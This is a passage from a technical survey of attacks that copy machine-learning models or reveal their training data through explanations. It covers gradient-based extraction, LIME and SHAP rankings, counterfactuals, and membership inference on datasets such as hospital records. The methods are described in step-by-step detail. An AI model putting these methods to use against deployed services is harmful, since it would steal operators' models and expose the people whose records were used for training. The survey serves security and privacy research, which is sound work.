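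The attack then works through the network layer by layer. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate what the second layer receives and undo the first layer's effect on each jump. Inactive units in the first layer hide some of the weights, so the attacker collects jumps from several places and combines the partial results. Two partial vectors belong to the same unit if the entries they share are in the same proportion. The attacker finds the constant terms, which the 2018 algorithm left out, from the position of each unit's boundary, where the unit's total input is zero. Finding the missing signs was long the hardest part. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov needed exponential time to find them, and that later work reduced this to polynomial time.

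Some multi-layer networks can also provably be recovered from output values alone. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives an algorithm for those with polynomial units and a convex output. Its query bound has a term proportional to dr, where d is the number of inputs and r the width of the layers, plus terms that depend on the width and depth but not on d. The dr term has the same form as the dh in the two-layer case, which suggests that gradients would again save the most queries when a model has many inputs.

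Other attacks need only the predicted class. They follow the decision boundary and look for places where it bends, which happens when a hidden unit switches on or off. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented a version they described as polynomial in time and queries. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this for deep networks. In models trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, some units stay active for almost every input, and the number of queries needed to find an input that switches them off can grow exponentially with depth. Missing these units causes errors in later layers, although the paper gives an algorithm that recovers the other units despite these errors. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the recovery of signs from labels and avoids an exponential search.

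In 2026, researchers extended the attacks to convolutional networks. Networks with average pooling, which summarizes each small region of an image by its mean, can be copied from their output labels. For networks with max pooling, which keeps the largest value instead, the known attacks require raw scores, and extraction from labels alone remains an open problem. An operator who returns only labels from a max-pooling network is therefore safe from this family of attacks for now, but would lose that protection by also returning a gradient map.

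All of these methods rely on gradients, which decision trees and many other models for tabular data do not have. Attackers of those models instead use counterfactual explanations or LIME or SHAP rankings. *Cutpurse* (2026) measures how much the rankings contribute to the attack.

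## Copying a model with LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

An attacker who wants to copy a model without access to its gradients has to choose queries well. A surrogate learns most from records near the decision boundary, where a poor copy is most likely to disagree with the target. Explanations can help the attacker find such records. Some only identify the features that matter to the decision, while others give a value at which the decision changes.

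### A lender with a single rule

Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $42,000 and ignores the rest of the application. An attacker who doesn't know this applies with an income of $30,000, and the lender refuses. Of the lender's past customers, a quarter earned less than $35,000, half less than $50,000 and three quarters less than $70,000. The table shows what the attacker could learn from each kind of answer, and whether the answer would differ if the threshold were $45,000.

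| Answer | Threshold of 42 | Threshold of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Refused | Refused |
| Ranking from SHAP or LIME | Income first | Income first |
| LIME's bin for income | 35 or less | 35 or less |
| Nearest counterfactual | Income of 42 | Income of 45 |

The ranking shows the attacker which feature to vary, income, and that the others can be left alone. That could save effort on a long application form, but the ranking doesn't include a value to try. LIME's output does include a value, because by default LIME sorts each continuous feature into bins before fitting its linear model and reports the bin that contains the applicant. The bin edges come from past customers' incomes, so they don't move when the threshold does.

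An attacker who sees only labels and knows that 30 is too low and 100 is enough can find the threshold to the nearest thousand by repeatedly halving the range, with at most seven more queries. The nearest counterfactual gives the threshold immediately. It also shows that no income within 12 of the applicant's would have changed the decision, because the service would otherwise have returned that income.

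An attacker can learn more from the SHAP value than from the ranking. In this model, every refused applicant's SHAP value for income is the negative of the share of background records that the lender would approve. If the value is −0.6, the lender would approve 60% of those records, so the threshold is at the 40th percentile of the incomes in them. An attacker who roughly knows how incomes are distributed could then estimate the threshold. The best-known attack with SHAP explanations uses only the order of the values.

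### Explain a record, change it, query again

*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) uses rankings and bin edges to extract decision trees, logistic regression and other common models for tabular data. The service returns a label and a LIME or SHAP explanation. The attacker knows the model type, the class names and each feature's range, and has a few seed records.

The attacker sends a seed record and picks the features, usually three, with the largest weights in the explanation. For each feature, the attacker makes new records that differ from the seed in that feature alone and adds them to a queue. The attacker sends, explains and alters each queued record in the same way, stopping when the query limit is reached. A cap on the number of records per class keeps common classes from crowding out rare ones. Finally, the attacker trains a surrogate on all the records and the target's labels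 for them.

One of the paper's examples uses Crop, a dataset that matches soil and weather measurements to crops. The target model classifies a record as orange, and LIME ranks humidity, potassium and phosphorus highest. The record's humidity is 91.71, in a bin with a lower edge of about 88.5, so the attacker changes it to 88.49 and sends the record again. SHAP provides no bin edges, so the attacker has to move a chosen distance from the current value. With a step of 10, potassium could go from 9 to either 19 or −1, and the attacker uses 19 because a negative value is impossible.

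The attack took fewer queries than older ones. On Adult Income, a census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000, it copied a decision tree with 93.7% fidelity in 1,000 queries. An older attack, path finding, made a perfect copy but took 18,323 queries and needed the service to identify the leaf of the tree that each record reached. For logistic regression on the same data, the newer attack reached 99.8% fidelity in 1,000 queries, while an older one made a perfect copy in 1,485.

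These comparisons don't show what the explanations contributed, because the older attacks also used a different query strategy and were designed to produce an exact copy. On a breast cancer dataset, a surrogate trained on five seed records per class did well before the attacker had generated any queries. Oksuz and colleagues also found that following the ranking too closely can lower fidelity. On Adult Income with logistic regression, fidelity never rose above 77% when the attacker changed only the top feature of each record, but it reached 95% with the top five.

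The method fails on images, where a single pixel carries too little weight to guide a query.

### Rankings against random choice

*Cutpurse*, by Magara, Zhang and colleagues, measures separately how much the ranking and the bin edges contribute to the attack. Of its six datasets, Crop, Breast Cancer and Pendigits (handwritten digits stored as pen coordinates) have only continuous features, Nursery and Mushroom have only categorical ones, and Adult Income has both. The targets were logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbors, decision trees and random forests, giving 30 combinations of dataset and model type. The attacker had 1,000 queries, or 100 for Breast Cancer.

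For each combination, Magara and colleagues retrained the target on ten splits of the data and averaged the surrogates' fidelity. They say the original study reported the surrogate that agreed best with the target on the evaluation data, which would make an attack look better than it is.

Magara and colleagues first tested the rankings by replacing the top three features with three random ones and changing nothing else. Using the SHAP ranking instead of random features changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35). For LIME, the average change was −0.64 points (−2.53 to +1.18). Individual results varied much more. On Mushroom, the SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression. The researchers found no rule an attacker could use to predict for which targets the ranking would help.

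Knowing the important features doesn't help, probably because an attacker who always changes the top features collects records that barely differ in the others, so the surrogate never learns how those other features affect the output. The original study's poor result with only the top feature fits this explanation, but neither paper tests it directly.

The test covers only one use of SHAP, because AUTOLYCUS uses the values just to rank the features. In the credit example, two sets of SHAP values were enough to recover a linear model exactly. An operator therefore shouldn't conclude from the test that SHAP values are safe to release.

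### Where LIME's bin edges come from

The second test kept the LIME ranking and changed the attacker's starting point. One version moved one unit past the edges of the record's bin, and the other moved one unit from the record's own value. Starting from the edges raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average (interval 2.70 to 11.14). Most of the gain came from Crop, where this added 15 to 41 points depending on the target, and from Pendigits, where it added 8 to 19 points for three of the five targets.

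Part of this gain may come from comparing bin edges with a weak alternative, a step of one unit. Such a step takes a rainfall reading from 101 to 102, which will seldom change the recommended crop, while a jump to a bin edge can cover much more of the range. A longer step from the record's own value might have achieved some of the same improvement without using bin edges.

The attacker doesn't need the service to supply the edges. By default, LIME places them at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the background data, and anyone with similar data can estimate those. Magara and colleagues tested this on the 12 combinations in which edges had reliably helped, computing the attacker's edges from the tenth of each dataset set aside for the attacker. These edges did slightly better than the service's, by 0.71 points on average.

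The attacker needed very little data for this. On Crop, edges derived from one record per class, 17 in all, added 40.7 points for logistic regression, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges. Pendigits required more data. The attacker's edges added 12.9 points for logistic regression with one record per class and 16.6 with five, compared with 18.6 for the service's edges.

The service's edges did give an advantage when the attacker's records came from only a few classes. With records from 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges beat the attacker's in all eight combinations tested, by 5.41 points on average. But the attacker lost far more from having seeds from so few classes (about 20 points by itself) than from computing the edges from so few classes (1.3 points).

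LIME can also use labels to choose edges, by fitting a small decision tree to each feature. These edges depend on more than the background data, but an attacker can imitate them by fitting the same kind of tree to the target's predictions for the seed records. With two seeds per class, the results were within 3.7 points of those from the service's edges in all seven combinations reported, and sometimes better.

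*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) considers lenders whose models consist of if-then rules and who explain a refusal by quoting the rule behind it. A lender with a single rule might answer "income below 42". An attacker can then try a value just past the stated limit, as in AUTOLYCUS, but here the limit is the model's real threshold. The rule also reveals the decision for every other applicant it covers. Zhong and colleagues argue that such models deserve more concern than those explained with LIME or SHAP, because lenders need truthful explanations and these reveal the model's actual reasoning.

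### An attack that needs no explanations

Since random features work as well as ranked ones and the attacker can compute the bin edges, an attacker does not need LIME. Magara and colleagues built such an attack, also called Cutpurse, which requests only predictions. The attacker first computes bin edges from the available records and then uses the query budget in three phases.

In the first phase, the attacker makes up to 15 new records by mixing or altering the seeds. The new records should be far from those already collected, but close enough to the seeds to be realistic. The attacker keeps those that the target classifies with a probability above 80%. In the second phase, the attacker looks for the decision boundary, using up to ten pairs of seeds with different predictions. For each pair, they build a record between the two seeds, then halve the distance between this record and the second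 seed eight times, each time keeping the half in which the prediction changes. In the third phase, the attacker runs the AUTOLYCUS procedure with random features and the edges they made themselves.

The table averages the paper's fidelity results over the targets for the four datasets with continuous features and for the two without.

| Attack | Explanations used | Continuous features | Categories only |
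|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | None | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS, service withholds edges | Ranking | 63.3% | 82.4% |
| AUTOLYCUS | Ranking and edges | 72.7% | 83.6% |
| Random features, attacker's own edges | None | 73.7% | 82.8% |
| Cutpurse | None | 79.6% | 81.1% |

The third and fourth rows come closest to measuring marginal leakage, because both attackers have the same records and follow the same procedure. Over all 30 combinations, the attacker without explanations was ahead by 0.46 points, with an interval from −1.25 to +2.19, so the explanations added nothing measurable. The attacker in the first row does not use the background data, so comparing the first and third rows would misleadingly suggest a leak of almost nine points on continuous features.

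Cutpurse beats AUTOLYCUS by about 7.0 points on datasets with continuous features. This lead comes from better queries, so it is not further evidence of what explanations reveal.

The results also show that withholding the bin edges is a poor defense. It cuts AUTOLYCUS's fidelity for logistic regression on Crop from 80.4% to 39.5%, but Cutpurse reaches 91.6% on the same target without the edges. On continuous features, Cutpurse does 16.3 points better on average than AUTOLYCUS does against a service that withholds them.

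These findings depend on the attacker having realistic seed records, one per class in the main comparison, and training a surrogate of the same type as the target. Cutpurse also uses the class probabilities to filter new records, while AUTOLYCUS needs only labels. With 100 queries, Cutpurse can do worse than AUTOLYCUS because its first two phases use up to 55 of them, but in the reported examples it was ahead at 250 queries. The experiments cover the default versions of LIME and SHAP but no neural networks.

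The results are also less clear for categorical features. Bin edges are meaningless when the numbers are arbitrary codes for categories, and Cutpurse falls 2.5 points behind AUTOLYCUS on the Nursery and Mushroom datasets. In the table, the ranking alone seems to add almost 4 points there, but this may be chance, since separate tests of ranked against random features don't show a consistent gain on these datasets.

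### Counterfactuals as training data

A counterfactual depends on the model's decisions, so it can reveal something that the attacker couldn't have worked out from any amount of background data, such as the lender's threshold of 42.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to use counterfactuals for extraction. Their attacker sends a batch of records, receives a counterfactual for each, and trains a surrogate on the records and counterfactuals together. The service generates the counterfactuals with DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals close to the input and can return several different ones. The attack doesn't need the nearest counterfactual, which DiCE isn't guaranteed to find.

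The targets were small neural networks trained on Adult Income, COMPAS (records of criminal offenders in Florida) and Default Credit (Taiwanese credit card customers). After 1,000 queries, the surrogates' fidelity was about 94% on Adult Income, 93% on COMPAS and 98% on Default Credit. A baseline attack that used only predictions reached 81% on Adult Income with 8,059 queries and 89% on Default Credit with 4,948.

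That baseline looks too weak. Its surrogates were 76.06% accurate on Adult Income and 77.86% accurate on Default Credit, about what they would have scored by always predicting the larger class. Counterfactuals prevent this failure because each record comes with a counterfactual from the other class, which balances the training data. An attacker could also balance the data without counterfactuals, by choosing or weighting records, so the 13-point gap on Adult Income probably overstates how much counterfactuals leak.

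Fidelity also depends on how realistic the inputs are. An attacker who knew only how each feature of Adult Income was distributed still reached 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries. With uniformly random records, fidelity was 84% to 86%. The survey by Oksuz and colleagues lists another study by Kuppa and Le-Khac, in which an attack using counterfactuals beat a prediction-only attack on security data.

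Training a surrogate on a mix of ordinary records and counterfactuals can put its decision boundary in the wrong place. In the example with a single rule, the attacker has a refused income of 30 and its counterfactual, an approved income of 42. A surrogate trained on these two records will tend to put its threshold halfway between them, at 36, and will wrongly approve incomes from 36 up to 42. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) call this decision boundary shift in *DualCF*. They fix it by sending the counterfactual back to the service and asking for its counterfactual, which might be 41.9. The attacker then drops the original record and trains on 41.9 and 42, so the halfway point is almost exactly at the service's own threshold.

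Wang and colleagues tested DualCF on two synthetic datasets and three real ones, two about credit and one about house prices, with small neural networks as targets. When the attacker had few queries, surrogates trained with DualCF agreed with the target more often than those from earlier attacks. The advantage shrank as the number of queries grew, because enough predictions will train a good surrogate anyway.

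DualCF requires a service that gives counterfactuals in both directions, so a lender would also have to tell approved applicants what would have got them refused. Lenders have little reason to do this, and Wang and colleagues suggest restricting counterfactuals to one direction as a countermeasure. This would stop the second request but not the earlier attack. Attackers can also reduce the shift by changing how they train the surrogate. Dissanayake and Dutta changed the loss function that it minimizes. The changed loss can still lead to overfitting when queries are few, so *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) proposes a surrogate based on prototypes, or representative examples.

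### When one counterfactual is enough

An attacker may not have to train anything to copy a linear model. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one exact counterfactual can reveal the whole decision boundary, depending on how the service measures distance.

The credit model from the first section has weights of 0.04 for income, −0.10 for debt and −0.8 for missed payments. The refused applicant had an income of 50, a debt of 20 and one missed payment. By straight-line distance, the nearest point on the boundary has an income of 50.037, a debt of 19.908 and 0.263 missed payments. The changes are +0.037, −0.092 and −0.737, in the same proportions as the weights, because the shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle and the weights point in that direction. The attacker now knows the direction of the boundary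 and a point on it. The scale of the weights remains unknown, but it doesn't affect any decision.

Services can also measure distance by adding up the absolute changes, which tends to give explanations that are easier to follow. The nearest counterfactual then changes only missed payments, from 1 to 0.25. The attacker learns that missed payments have the largest weight, but not how large the other two weights are. Otto and colleagues show that, with this distance measure, p + 1 counterfactuals are enough to copy a model with p features, or four for the credit model. The same bound holds if the service measures distance by the largest single change.

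Some services may prefer robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough past the boundary that small changes won't reverse the decision. An attacker needs roughly twice as many queries to copy the model from these, because each starting record also needs a label. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the safety margin.

But an applicant can't have 0.263 missed payments. Otto and colleagues assume that every feature can take any value and that the service always finds the exact optimum. A service that returned only possible applicants would round or restrict the answer, so the changes would no longer be proportional to the weights.

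### Recovering a tree exactly

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses a more powerful service to copy decision trees and random forests without errors. The attacker submits a record and a region, and the service returns the nearest counterfactual inside that region or reports that there is none.

Suppose the attacker knows that incomes at the single-rule lender run from 0 to 100. The attacker first asks about the midpoint, 50. The lender approves it, and the explanation gives the nearest refused income as just under 42. The attacker then splits the range at 42 and asks about the middle of each part, restricting the counterfactual search to that part. Neither search finds a counterfactual, so everyone within each part gets the same decision. After three queries the attacker has the whole rule and proof that it is complete, which training-based attacks cannot provide.

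With more features, the attacker divides the input space into boxes. In the paper's example, two features each run from 0 to 1. The attacker queries the center, (0.5, 0.5), and receives the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the attacker cuts the square at 0.4 on that feature. Querying the upper part then gives a cut at 0.7 on the first feature. The attacker continues until no box contains a counterfactual. The resulting tree may be structured differently from the operator's, but it makes the same decision for every input. The same method copies a random forest as a single tree.

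In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the product of the number of thresholds on each feature, so five features with ten thresholds each could require on the order of 100,000 queries. If the decisions alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the attacker has to visit every square. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other attack that repeatedly divides the input space can offer a better worst-case guarantee relative to an attacker who already knows the model and only has to verify it.

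Actual trees were much easier to copy. On Adult Income and COMPAS, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path finding to make a perfect copy. It also reached higher fidelity than DualCF and the method of Aïvodji and colleagues for any given number of queries. For random forests trained on COMPAS, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes, probably because many trees in a large forest repeat each other.

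The same experiments showed that exact counterfactuals aren't always better for an attacker. The two training-based attacks did better with DiCE's approximate counterfactuals than with the nearest possible ones, because the approximate ones were more varied and didn't all lie next to the boundary. But the tree attack depends on an exact search. If the service fails to find a counterfactual that exists, the attacker will treat a box with mixed decisions as uniform and copy it wrongly.

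Magara and colleagues point out that deployed services rarely accept a region along with the record. A tool that advises refused applicants might come close if it lets them state which features they can change and by how much. For the attack to work, the tool would also have to use an exact search, explain approvals as well as refusals, and add no differential-privacy noise to its counterfactuals.

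## Recovering training records and private inputs from explanations

Copying a model harms its operator, but explanations can also harm the people who supplied the training records and the people who use the model. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain cancer, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis. An explanation of a prediction can also reveal what a user submitted, even if that user's records were never in the training data.

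An attacker who targets the training data usually already has a person's record and wants to know whether the model learned from it, while one who targets a user has the explanation and wants to recover the record the user submitted.

### Why confident predictions have small gradients

A model is often more certain about its training records than about new ones, and its gradients show how certain it is. As in the credit example, a logistic model's probability p changes with each feature at the rate

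∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p)wᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and falls toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, reduce the whole gradient to one number, its variance across the features:

Var(g) = Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

Here ḡ is the mean of the gradient's entries. Halving every entry cuts the variance to a quarter, so for the logistic model

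Var(g) = [p(1 − p)]² × Var(w)

The weights of the credit model have a variance of 0.405. For an applicant with a 0.6 probability of approval, p(1 − p) is 0.24 and the variance of the gradient is 0.0233. At a probability of 0.99, p(1 − p) is 0.0099 and the variance is about 0.00004. The variance at 0.6 is about 588 times the variance at 0.99. This ratio is the same for every logistic model because the variance of the weights cancels.

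The attack follows directly. The attacker requests an explanation for a record and calls the record a member if

Var(g) ≤ τ

for some threshold τ. If the model gave every training record a probability of 0.99 and every other record 0.6, any threshold between the two variances would separate them perfectly.

Overfitting pushes a model toward this situation. Training typically minimizes −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to the model's score is −(1 − p), so training keeps pushing p toward 1 for the training records, though the push weakens as p rises. For other records, p rises only to the extent that they resemble the training records. In a model that generalizes well, both groups have similar probabilities, and the variance cannot distinguish them. Even in an overfitted model, the rule will wrongly flag new records that are easy to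 classify.

The attacker still needs a value for the threshold τ. Shokri and colleagues measure the worst case with the best possible threshold, which only someone who already knows which records were in the training data could find. Their practical attacker trains shadow models, imitations of the target built from similar data, and uses the threshold that works best on them. With three shadow models, this attacker did nearly as well as with the best possible threshold. An attacker can also search for the threshold by querying the service repeatedly, as a later section explains.

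### Where the variance rule works

Shokri and colleagues tested the rule on neural networks for six datasets. Half of the records in each test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gradient variance beats guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 98% | 52% | Yes |
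| CIFAR-100 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital (diabetes patients) | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult Income | 85% | 85% | No |

The rule fails on Hospital and Adult Income, as the theory predicts, because those models barely overfit. But it also fails on CIFAR-100, even though that model has the widest gap between training and test accuracy. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to large differences in variance between images, which obscure the effect of membership. Giving the attacker the whole gradient instead of its variance hardly improved the results on CIFAR-10.

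The correlation between gradient size and training-set membership also depends on the number of features. On synthetic data, it was almost zero with up to about 100 features, appeared at around 1,000, and weakened again when there were too many features for the network to fit its training set.

Attacks using Integrated Gradients worked about as well as attacks using plain gradients, while attacks using SmoothGrad or LIME did no better than guessing. The LIME result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each LIME explanation took several seconds to compute, so Shokri and colleagues used models trained on only 1,000 records, and the gradient attack on these models also failed for the Purchase dataset. Texas was the only dataset where the gradient attack worked and the LIME attack failed.

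Shokri and colleagues also gave an attacker the explanation, the prediction and the loss together. This attacker did no better than one who had only the most informative of the three. In the logistic model, the variance depends on the record only through the probability p, so a caller who sees p gains nothing from the gradient. The same reasoning may explain their result. The explanation leaks membership mainly when the service returns only a label, because it then reveals the confidence the operator withheld.

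### Gradients of scores and gradients of probabilities

Quan and colleagues dispute the finding that images and LIME are safe. They argue that the earlier attack explained the raw score of one class (the logit) when it should have explained the probability, which also depends on the other classes. In the logistic model the choice decides everything. The gradient of the raw score is w for every applicant, so its variance carries no information about membership. With several classes, the gradient of the probability fᵢ is

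∇fᵢ = fᵢ × (∇Fᵢ − Σⱼ fⱼ∇Fⱼ)

where the Fⱼ are the logits. As fᵢ approaches 1, the sum approaches ∇Fᵢ and the bracket shrinks to zero. A gradient of the logit alone has no such factor.

They tested both versions on the same models, with equal numbers of members and non-members. The attacker knew 200 of the training records and used them to tune the attack. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

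| Dataset | Logit gradient | Probability gradient | LIME | Loss, with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | 51.8 | 66.8 | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 73.8 | 76.8 |
| HAR | 48.9 | 58.9 | – | 60.0 |
| Purchase | 56.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Texas | 64.2 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 82.3 |

SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM also leaked about as much as plain gradients wherever Quan and colleagues could apply them. The new version increases the attacker's advantage over guessing on all five datasets. Quan and colleagues claim that it at least doubles this advantage, but on Texas the advantage rises only from 14.2 points to 23.0.

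The two papers disagree about what the original experiment measured. Shokri and colleagues define the gradient explanation as the slope of the model's output probabilities, not its logits. But Quan and colleagues got 51% using logits on CIFAR-10, close to the original failure, which suggests that the original code may have used logits too. Either way, operators shouldn't rely on the older result as evidence that image explanations, SmoothGrad or LIME protect the training data.

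The last column of the table shows that attackers can identify training records without explanations. An attacker who knows a record's true label and sees the model's probabilities can compute the loss, and the attack based on that loss was the most accurate on every dataset. On Texas, even the gap rule, which calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, was right 77.8% of the time. Both attacks require the true label, but someone who holds a patient's full record may well know the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

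### Why average accuracy misleads

All of these percentages come from tests in which half the records were members. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 patients, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, and uses an attack that correctly classifies 80% of both members and non-members. It flags 800 members and wrongly flags 19,800 other patients, so a flagged patient has about a 4% chance of being a member, which is too low to act on.

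Another attack might find only 5% of the members but have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand. It would flag 50 members and 99 non-members, so about a third of the flagged patients would be members. If half the patients on the list were members, 98% of those flagged would be. In a balanced test this attack is right 52.5% of the time, so it would look little better than guessing if a paper reported only average accuracy.

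The area under the curve (AUC), another common measure, has the same weakness. It is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so it averages over all thresholds, including many that no careful attacker would use. Measuring the share of members found at a low false-positive rate avoids this problem.

A single threshold for all records tends to do badly on this measure. An easy image gets a low variance whether or not the model trained on it, so the lowest variances include many non-members. A likelihood-ratio attack judges each record by its own standard:

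Λ = P(v | the record was in the training data) / P(v | it was not)

where v is the variance of the explanation. The attacker can estimate both probabilities by training shadow models with and without the record. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* introduces attacks of this type on image classifiers that developers have adapted from large pretrained models. It reports much more success than earlier explanation attacks had, particularly at low false-positive rates. The differences between images that defeated the shared threshold therefore don't protect the training data from an attacker who can afford to calibrate for each image.

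### Removing the pixels that matter

*Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the saliency map to guide further queries. The attacker requests a map for an image and removes the most important pixels in stages, filling each hole with a weighted average of the neighboring pixels. After each stage, the attacker resubmits the image and records how far the model's confidence has fallen. The attacker also runs a second series, removing the least important pixels first.

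Liu and colleagues found that the model's confidence falls faster for members than for non-members as the attack removes important pixels, probably because the model relies more heavily on specific details of its training images. This is consistent with members having small gradients, because a gradient measures the response to a tiny change, whereas this attack removes large parts of the image. The difference persisted among images with losses below 0.01, where an attack based on loss alone can't separate members from non-members.

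The attacker repeats the procedure on a shadow model, whose training data they know, and uses the results to train a small network that recognizes members of the training set. This network also receives each image's loss and class, so the attacker needs the model's probabilities and the true label. In the main tests, the attacker also knows the target's architecture and has images from the same source as its training data.

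The results for CIFAR-100 show where the gain came from. The ranges cover seven explanation methods.

| Attack | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard shadow-model attack, predictions only | 0.5% | 0.718 |
| Liu and colleagues, no explanations | 3.9% | 0.935 |
| Liu and colleagues, maps from the attacker's own model | 2.2–3.7% | 0.915–0.931 |
| Liu and colleagues, maps from the target | 4.3–5.2% | 0.932–0.940 |

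Without explanations, the attacker divided each image into segments of similar color and texture and removed those instead. Removing these segments alone accounts for most of the improvement over the standard attack. Using the operator's maps raised the share of members found by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points and made practically no difference to the AUC. Using maps from the attacker's own model gave worse results than using no maps.

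Explanations helped the attack more where it was weaker overall. On CIFAR-10, the share of members found rose from 0.6% without explanations to between 1.0% and 1.3% with them. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of the same kinds of images, it rose from 0.5% to around 2%. With explanations, the attack found roughly two to four times as many members, but it still missed about 98% of them.

Liu and colleagues also combined their method with stronger attacks. A likelihood-ratio attack with 16 shadow models found 1.1% of CIFAR-10 members by itself and 2.6% with the new features. With 256 shadow models, the figures were 7.2% and 8.3%. The new features include the repeated queries as well as the maps, so these gains again overstate what the explanations contribute. The smaller gain with 256 shadow models shows that the method is less useful to an attacker with a large computing budget.

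### One request per record

The attack by Liu and colleagues sends many altered copies of each image, which an operator might notice. XposedMIA, the attack by Hamdache and colleagues, needs only one request per target because it uses the explanation to measure the record's distance from the decision boundary. With a counterfactual, this is the distance between the record and the returned alternative. For example, an applicant with an income of 30 who receives a counterfactual with an income of 42 is 12 away from the boundary.

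For LIME, the attacker uses the coefficients e and the intercept b of the local linear model:

d = |e·x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖

Suppose the coefficients are 0.3 and −0.4 and the local model gives the record a probability of 0.9. That probability is 0.4 above the 0.5 threshold, and the coefficient vector has length 0.5, so the distance is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The numerator estimates the model's confidence, so a service that withholds probabilities but returns LIME's intercept still reveals most of that information.

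Members usually lie farther from the boundary than non-members, but not with every explanation method. The attacker therefore takes records whose membership is known and tries each observed distance as a threshold, first labelling the records above it as members, then those below it. The attacker keeps the direction that gives more correct answers and sets the threshold where the attack is equally accurate for members and non-members.

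The table shows the percentage of correct answers, again with equal numbers of members and non-members. The attacks in the last two columns get only predicted labels from the model. The gap rule also needs the true label, and the boundary search by Choquette-Choo and colleagues sends about 10,000 queries per record.

| Dataset | LIME | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres | Gap rule | Boundary search |
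|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 95.0 | 69.2 | 87.4 |
| Location | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 66.1 | 89.2 |
| Texas-100 | 64.0 | 62.7 | 76.3 | 82.0 | 65.2 | 80.3 |

On Adult Income, where the model hardly overfits, every explanation method left the attacker close to 50%. On Texas-100, LIME and NICE did slightly worse than the gap rule. The boundary search did better than all four explanation methods on Location, although its figures come from different target models. Explanations greatly reduce the number of queries the attacker needs. A single counterfactual gives a good estimate of the distance, while a caller with only labels and a few hundred queries per record gets a poor one.

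Hamdache and colleagues say the attack can be calibrated with as few as 30 known records. Their main results for tabular data used 270 to 300 members and as many non-members. The smaller figure comes from separate tests, which support it fairly well. With 30 records from each group, the attack on Purchase-100 using Wachter counterfactuals was right 92.8% of the time. With two from each group, it recognized 98.8% of members but only 73.6% of non-members, because the threshold was in the wrong place.

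The service can leak membership even when it finds no counterfactual. On Texas-100, Growing Spheres failed for 21.6% of members and 4.1% of non-members, because members tend to lie beyond the range of its search. An error message was therefore about five times as likely for a member.

The paper gives no results at low false-positive rates. Its best result, 95% on Purchase-100, corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 4% to 6%. An attack with these error rates, applied to the list of 100,000 patients, would flag more than 900 of the 1,000 members, along with at least 3,600 people who were not in the training data. Between 13% and 20% of the flagged patients would be members. This is a serious leak if the attacker already has other reasons to suspect that a particular person is a member, but the attack can't reliably identify members from the list alone.

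The attack also works on images. Hamdache and colleagues tested it on counterfactuals made by blurring parts of an image until its predicted class changes, and on others made by altering the image with a generative model. On CIFAR-10, the attacker was right 72% of the time with the blurred images and 84% with the generated ones.

Hamdache and colleagues cite only one direct comparison of attacks with and without counterfactuals. Ezzeddine and colleagues ran a shadow-model attack on brainwave recordings, and its success rate rose from about 58% without information from counterfactuals to 77% with it.

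### Explanations that contain training records

Some explanations return training records outright. An explanation based on influence shows the caller the training examples that most affected a prediction. The influence of a training record z on the prediction for x is

I(z, x) = L(x; model trained without z) − L(x; model trained with z)

where L is the loss. The service returns the records with the largest absolute influence, and every record it returns is certainly a member.

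To test whether a particular record was in the training data, the attacker submits it and checks whether the explanation includes it. Shokri and colleagues found that training records often appear in the explanations of their own predictions. The test has no false positives, so the attacker can be confident about each record that appears, not just accurate on average.

An attacker who has no records to test can try to recover the whole training set. Random queries soon stop revealing new records because a few odd ones, such as mislabeled examples near a boundary, influence almost every prediction, so the same ones keep appearing. Shokri and colleagues designed an algorithm that queries parts of the input space where the records already found have no influence. With high-dimensional data, it recovered almost the entire training set. For data with few features, they used each recovered record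 as the next query and recovered a significant part of the set.

Unusual records are the most exposed because a model has few similar examples to learn from, so each one has a large influence. Shokri and colleagues found that members of minority groups were at high risk of having their records revealed for this reason. An explanation service that returns the nearest training examples instead of the most influential ones would have a similar flaw, because querying it with a training record would return that same record.

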